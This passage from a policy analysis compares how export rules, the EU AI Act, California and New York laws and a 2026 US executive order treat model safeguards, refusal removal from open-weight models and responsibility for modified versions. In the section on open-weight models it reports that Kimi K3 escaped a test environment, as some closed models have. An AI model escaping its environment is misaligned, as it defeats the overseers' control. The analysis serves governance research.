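By Epoch AI's estimates, China's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not currently cover any released Chinese model either. Four released Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, have more than 2 trillion parameters. That number will probably grow quickly, since *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

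### Ease of evasion

A developer could not avoid the ENFORCE definition by adding refusals or making the model smaller. The clearest way to avoid the licensing power would have been for a foreign company to do the work without American help, since that power covered only United States persons.

ECCN 4E091 had a much larger gap, because it did not apply to published weights. A developer that could not get a licence to sell its weights to one foreign customer could publish them to the whole world. Few companies would give away a valuable model just to avoid the control, but the result is perverse if the aim is to keep dangerous weights from hostile governments. The rule on training data from other models also had a gap, because it did not count the operations used to train a published model. A developer could therefore copy abilities from a strong open-weight model and add to its count only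 the operations used to generate that model's answers.

Better methods would also have made the threshold less effective. A developer using them could get the same ability from fewer operations, and the threshold didn't count computation used to run the model, which can also improve its results.

ChinaTalk points out that China's parameter limit is easy to avoid because developers choose how large to make their models. A company could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters, though the top-ten condition might still cover that model if it was good enough. Developers also have a reason to publish large models before the catalogue takes effect, since weights already in the public domain will be exempt.

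### Whether an exporter can know in advance

Under ECCN 4E091, a developer could tell before training whether its model might be controlled, because developers set a computing budget at the start. The exclusions were harder to apply because they depended on the best model anyone else had published. An exporter could classify its own model using official guidance or ask BIS for a ruling. BIS also specified that improved methods should not lower the number of operations needed to match the best published model, so such improvements would not cause a closed model to lose its exclusion.

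The first two Chinese conditions are equally clear, but the third is unclear. The draft names no ranking body, rankings often disagree, and the relevant date is the date of export. A model could rank eleventh when a company signs a contract and tenth when it delivers the weights. Exporters must decide for themselves whether they are covered, and a cautious one would have to check many rankings on the day of export.

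The ENFORCE definition gave developers the least certainty. A developer could have attacked its own model before release, as OpenAI did, but the definition stated no score or budget, so the developer would not have known which results would exempt the model or when to stop trying. The regulations that were to replace the interim definition could have specified a score and a budget, or adopted a threshold in operations.

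## How AI safety laws treat safeguards and later modification

The EU, California and New York all decide which AI models their safety laws cover by setting a threshold for the number of computing operations used in training. These laws give developers duties, such as testing models and reporting accidents, but do not require a licence to sell models abroad. Adding safeguards barely changes the number of operations, so a developer cannot use them to take its model outside the law. Safeguards matter later, when a regulator asks whether the developer has controlled the risk.

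The laws differ more over modified versions. If a hobbyist removes the refusals from an open-weight model, a law could hold the original developer, the hobbyist, or nobody responsible.

### Coverage under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model falls in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Recital 111 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

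The definition compares a model with its rivals instead of with a fixed level of danger. If all the leading models could design pathogens, a model one generation behind might be able to as well without ranking among the most advanced. The presumption partly corrects for this, because a model's operation count stays the same as its rivals improve. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission must adjust the threshold when technological developments require it.

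The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including how readily the model learns new tasks and which tools it can use. The factor about learning new tasks is the closest the Act comes to the American phrase "could be modified", but it is only one of several.

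A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can contest the classification at the same time. *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, requires a developer contesting the classification to show that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". The FAQ gives a lack of high-impact capabilities as one possible argument and does not rule out others.

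Neither text makes clear whether safeguards count as "specific characteristics". The case is stronger for refusal training than for a classifier, because refusal training is part of the model's weights. But a developer would probably struggle to rely on either, since if safeguards kept a model from being classified, the developer would not be under the duty to maintain them. A developer that had filtered the training data would have a stronger argument, because filtering affects what the model can do. But the filtering would have to remove the systemic risk as a whole, and a model without knowledge of virology may still be excellent at hacking.

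Contesting a classification does not suspend the developer's duties. The European Commission explains that if it rejects the developer's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the developer. A developer whose model the Commission has designated individually can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

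### Testing without safeguards in the EU

Once the Act covers a model, its developer must test it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

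Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security treats latent capability much as OpenAI's internal rules do. Signatories must try to draw out a model's full abilities, using methods such as fine-tuning and better supporting software, and must at least match what realistic attackers could manage. After release, they must generally give some independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version "if it exists". A developer that has never made such a version apparently need not make one for the evaluators.

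The Code also requires safeguards to be robust enough against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the developer releases the model. A developer that keeps the weights private can rely partly on classifiers and account checks, but one that publishes them has to consider that others may remove the model's refusals. The experiments on refusal removal suggest that ordinary refusal training would not meet this requirement for a published model with dangerous underlying abilities.

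### When a modifier becomes responsible in the EU

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one, with a provider's duties, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes this as a case-by-case judgement, with a presumption that the change is significant if it took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

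A third is an enormous amount. *The open weight paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the figures for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights and which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual formula multiplies these by six:

6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The Llama model is therefore well above the EU's threshold. A third of its training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost roughly $27 million on the same assumptions about chips as for the AI Diffusion Rule. Someone who removes the model's refusals and publishes the result uses far less compute than this one-third threshold, though the change may matter more for public safety than spending $27 million to train the model for customer service.

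Someone modifying a model who does not know and cannot estimate how much computing power went into the original model uses a fixed figure instead. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* puts this figure at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. At the same prices, the computing power for the first figure would cost about $7 million.

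Lawyers disagree a little about how much weight to give the one-third figure. The Commission's FAQ treats it as the specific condition for becoming a provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, calls it an "indicative criterion" and notes that other factors could also make a change significant. On Orrick's reading, the Commission could argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model changes its systemic risk enough, however little computation it took. That argument fits the wording on systemic risk well, but it would surprise the many people who have relied on the FAQ. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

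Orrick also points out that the guidelines leave unclear whether successive modifications count together. For example, a company might retrain a model with 20% of the original computation in March and another 20% in September, which exceeds a third only when the two are combined. The same gap exists when different parties modify a model in turn, as in METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains an open model before a hobbyist removes the refusals.

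The duties of someone who passes the threshold for significant modification depend on the original model. If it was an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier only has to document the change and the new training data. If it had systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for that class, including notifying the European Commission. Few small businesses could do the safety testing expected of a leading laboratory, which makes the high threshold more reasonable. But the high threshold also means that no one has to test most models whose safeguards have been removed.

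### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, put more of the responsibility on the original developer. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. If the fine-tuning fell below either threshold, the original developer's duties extended to the modified copies as well as its own model.

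Of the line's two parts, the limit on computation would normally have been the deciding one, because 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $60 million on the assumptions used above. The attacker OpenAI imagined modifying gpt-oss, with a budget in the millions, would have stayed far below that limit, as would every hobbyist who removes refusals.

The bill required developers to take reasonable care, before releasing a model, to implement safeguards that would stop the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. They could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm. Their safety protocol had to explain how their tests dealt with modifications after training. Developers also had to be able to shut down all copies of the model they controlled, but this requirement did not cover weights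 that others had downloaded.

Reasonable care is a lower standard than a guarantee. If the developer of Model C had tested how hard the filtered biology was to restore, it would have had a respectable defence even if somebody later restored it. The developer of Model B would have had a much weaker defence, because it could hardly claim that it didn't expect anyone to remove the model's refusals. In effect, SB 1047 counted latent capability as the ENFORCE Act did, but it did so through the developer's duties, after a computation threshold had determined which models were covered.

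The bill also included a test of marginal risk, excluding from its definition of critical harm any harm that resulted from information an ordinary person could reasonably find from other public sources. Those sources could include smaller AI models, provided they were not covered models or copies of them, so the exclusion might have applied to more harms as small models improved.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings. His first objection applies to computation thresholds in general, but a year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

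### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

That law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer itself applied to an earlier model. Most of the law's duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for safeguards. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what mitigations it applies, and how it decides before a release whether those mitigations are adequate. It must also follow that framework, but a developer with an undemanding framework could comply with weak safeguards if it described them truthfully. The law also doesn't require developers to test a helpful-only version of a model, although a developer that measured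 only refusals would have to disclose this publicly and risk embarrassment.

The law has no equivalent of SB 1047's category of model derivatives. A person counts as a frontier developer only if they have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Someone who downloads a covered model and retrains it with a tenth of the original computation is therefore exempt, even though the resulting model took more than 10²⁶ operations in all. Developers must report some incidents in which a person modifies a model's weights without authorisation and somebody is hurt. This requirement would rarely apply to open-weight models, because their licences usually authorise modification.

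SB 53 also excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any risk from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook that contains the same information, but not to another chatbot that gives the same answers. Critics of marginal risk have asked for this kind of fixed baseline.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required tests of whether someone could misuse or modify the model, or combine it with other software, in a way that increased the risk. As in SB 1047, this reference to modification was part of the testing duties and did not affect which models were covered.

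Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amended act relies on published frameworks and drops the ban on deployment, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. New York therefore treats safeguards and modified versions in much the same way as California. The developer must describe its safeguards and follow that description, while a hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards has no duties.

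### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, returned to testing capability directly. It told officials to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government networks, decides whether a model qualifies. The benchmark does not measure biological or chemical danger.

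Coverage has mild consequences on paper. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The order's text does not mention safeguards or modified versions. Vinh Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Ferren and Nguyen, two commentaries from the Council on Foreign Relations), calls the definition of a covered model the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out. He argues that a model that looks unremarkable in isolated tests may become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to an automated system with access to real networks. He would have officials assess the whole system, including its software and how people deploy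 it, which would count some capability gains that a lawyer might otherwise call modification. He also warns that too broad a definition would overwhelm the few people able to do the tests.

Officials had 60 days to set the threshold, and they appear to have met the deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the framework was complete, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that its benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself is not classified, but the White House declined to publish it. In September, after a request and a lawsuit, the group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records, which were almost entirely redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework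 covers as an unanswered question.

No public document shows whether the NSA tests models with their safeguards off. The order's wording gives some reason to expect that it does, since a capability benchmark is of little use if the model refuses to answer. Officials also see models before release, when a developer could easily supply a helpful-only version, but the order does not entitle them to one. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra, but not which version the government received. The Commerce Department's testers did examine Fable 5's safeguards in June, but they did so for the export order, so their tests are weak evidence of how the NSA classifies models.

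Secrecy makes it harder for developers to plan. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that they may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026), from another law firm, advises developers to begin assessing their models' cyber capabilities internally and to allow for the 30 days in release plans. Developers that follow this advice still have to guess which safeguards to switch off for the assessments.

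The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, check the assessments. Such a centre could at least notice if testers had mistaken a model's refusals for a lack of ability.

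Some of the secrecy can be defended. Semafor's *View* suggests that the framework mainly gives the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it has reason to keep private. But that is a much stronger reason to withhold the test questions than the rules for which models are covered. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules have long published thresholds, such as encryption key length, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. The government could likewise disclose whether it tests models with safeguards on or off, which seems unlikely to help an attacker.

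The framework also leaves out open-weight models, which are the easiest for outsiders to modify. The White House excluded them in August, and Semafor cites a Politico report that the reviews would cover only top-tier products from American developers. Tech Policy Press's *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models* argues against the exclusion, partly because Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment, as some closed models have done. Kimi K3 did not break into anyone else's systems. The stronger reason to include open models is probably that nobody can recall their weights after release.

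| Text | Do safeguards affect coverage? | Do they affect compliance? | Who answers for a version modified by someone else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not under the presumption; unclear when a developer contests it | Yes, and the Code of Practice expects them to resist attacks | The modifier, usually only after using a third of the original computation |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No | Yes, through a duty of reasonable care | The original developer, up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning |
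| SB 53 | No | Yes, but the developer sets its own standard | Usually nobody |
| RAISE Act as amended | No | Much as in SB 53 | Usually nobody |
| Order of June 2026 | Not public | No duty to have safeguards | No provision |

### Federal proposals in late 2026

The main federal proposals of late 2026 do not repeat the ENFORCE Act's broad language. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the House discussion draft, comes closest to addressing modification, through its rules on a developer's own fine-tuning and on publishing weights. De Mooy also mentions the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to inform congressional leaders about serious incidents. An incident would trigger that duty, so it would not depend on estimates of latent capability.

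*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and officials would publish them within six months. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards.

The proposal draws on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities. The department sets those categories by what an unmitigated release of the material could do, then considers safety systems separately. If officials classified AI the same way, they would test models with safeguards off to set the required safety level, and with safeguards on to decide whether the developer had met it. Unlike with nuclear material, they would also have to decide how much retraining to assume.

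The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, applies to companies that sign it, so it doesn't need to define a dangerous model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. These layers are meant to check whether controls work, but the accord sets no common testing method, and an auditor could reasonably test only the products on sale. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls a month later. Those standards could specify tests of models without their safeguards. The accord doesn't cover outsiders who modify Meta's or OpenAI's open models, because they haven't signed it.

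An order issued alongside the accord gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. If later laws use that term as defined, it may matter whether the definition describes what a model can do or what users can get from it.

### What a computation threshold gains and loses

Regulators can use a threshold in computing operations to decide which models to examine without first settling what latent capabilities a model has. They don't have to agree on what "easily" means or how hard testers should try to draw out those capabilities. Developers also know their computing budgets in advance, so they can tell whether a model will cross the threshold.

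In comments on a California policy report, LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, suggested that a definition of covered models should track risk, resist circumvention, be clear, and be flexible. A definition based on computation does best on clarity. LawAI called computation an excellent initial filter, but recommended adding other tools, particularly capability evaluations, because computation tracks risk only roughly.

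Training compute can be a rough measure of capability, as Kimi K3 shows. Epoch AI's estimates for released Chinese models put K3 above the EU's compute threshold but at only a fifth of California's, so SB 53 would not cover an open-weight model that rivals leading American systems. Specialised biological models may be dangerous at a far smaller size, and President Biden's order set a lower threshold for them. The EU's power to designate models does not fill this gap well, because a designated model must be general-purpose and comparable to the most advanced ones.

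A threshold also covers large models that pose little danger. A company might train a large model inefficiently, or on carefully filtered data, and end up with one less dangerous than a rival's smaller model. In the EU, the company can contest the classification. SB 53 provides no such procedure, though California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. SB 53's duties are light enough that covering a harmless model does little harm, but a licence requirement based on the same threshold would be harder to justify.

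*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models. A regulator could then examine everything a company makes, including a small model with a dangerous speciality, without first proving that the model is dangerous. SB 53's revenue test is a partial version of this approach. For modified models, however, regulating developers has the same weakness as a computation threshold, because the people who remove a model's refusals are rarely large developers.

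Safeguards have little effect on which of models A to D are covered. If, as assumed earlier, A, B and C each took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and D took a tenth as many, the EU would presume that all four have systemic risk, and SB 53 would cover the first three. Under the June order, none of the four would be considered for their ability to help with biological weapons. Only A would be considered for its hacking ability, because the other three are open-weight.

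Under the EU's Code, A's developer could rely on its classifiers and C's developer on its filtering, if these safeguards held up in testing. B's developer would have to defend relying on refusals that anyone can remove. Under SB 53, B's developer could release the model if the developer's published framework allowed for such a release. If a company trained D on the missing biology, the EU would presume the company responsible only once the training reached about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost some $14 million. A hobbyist who removed B's refusals in an afternoon would probably have no duties under any of these laws.
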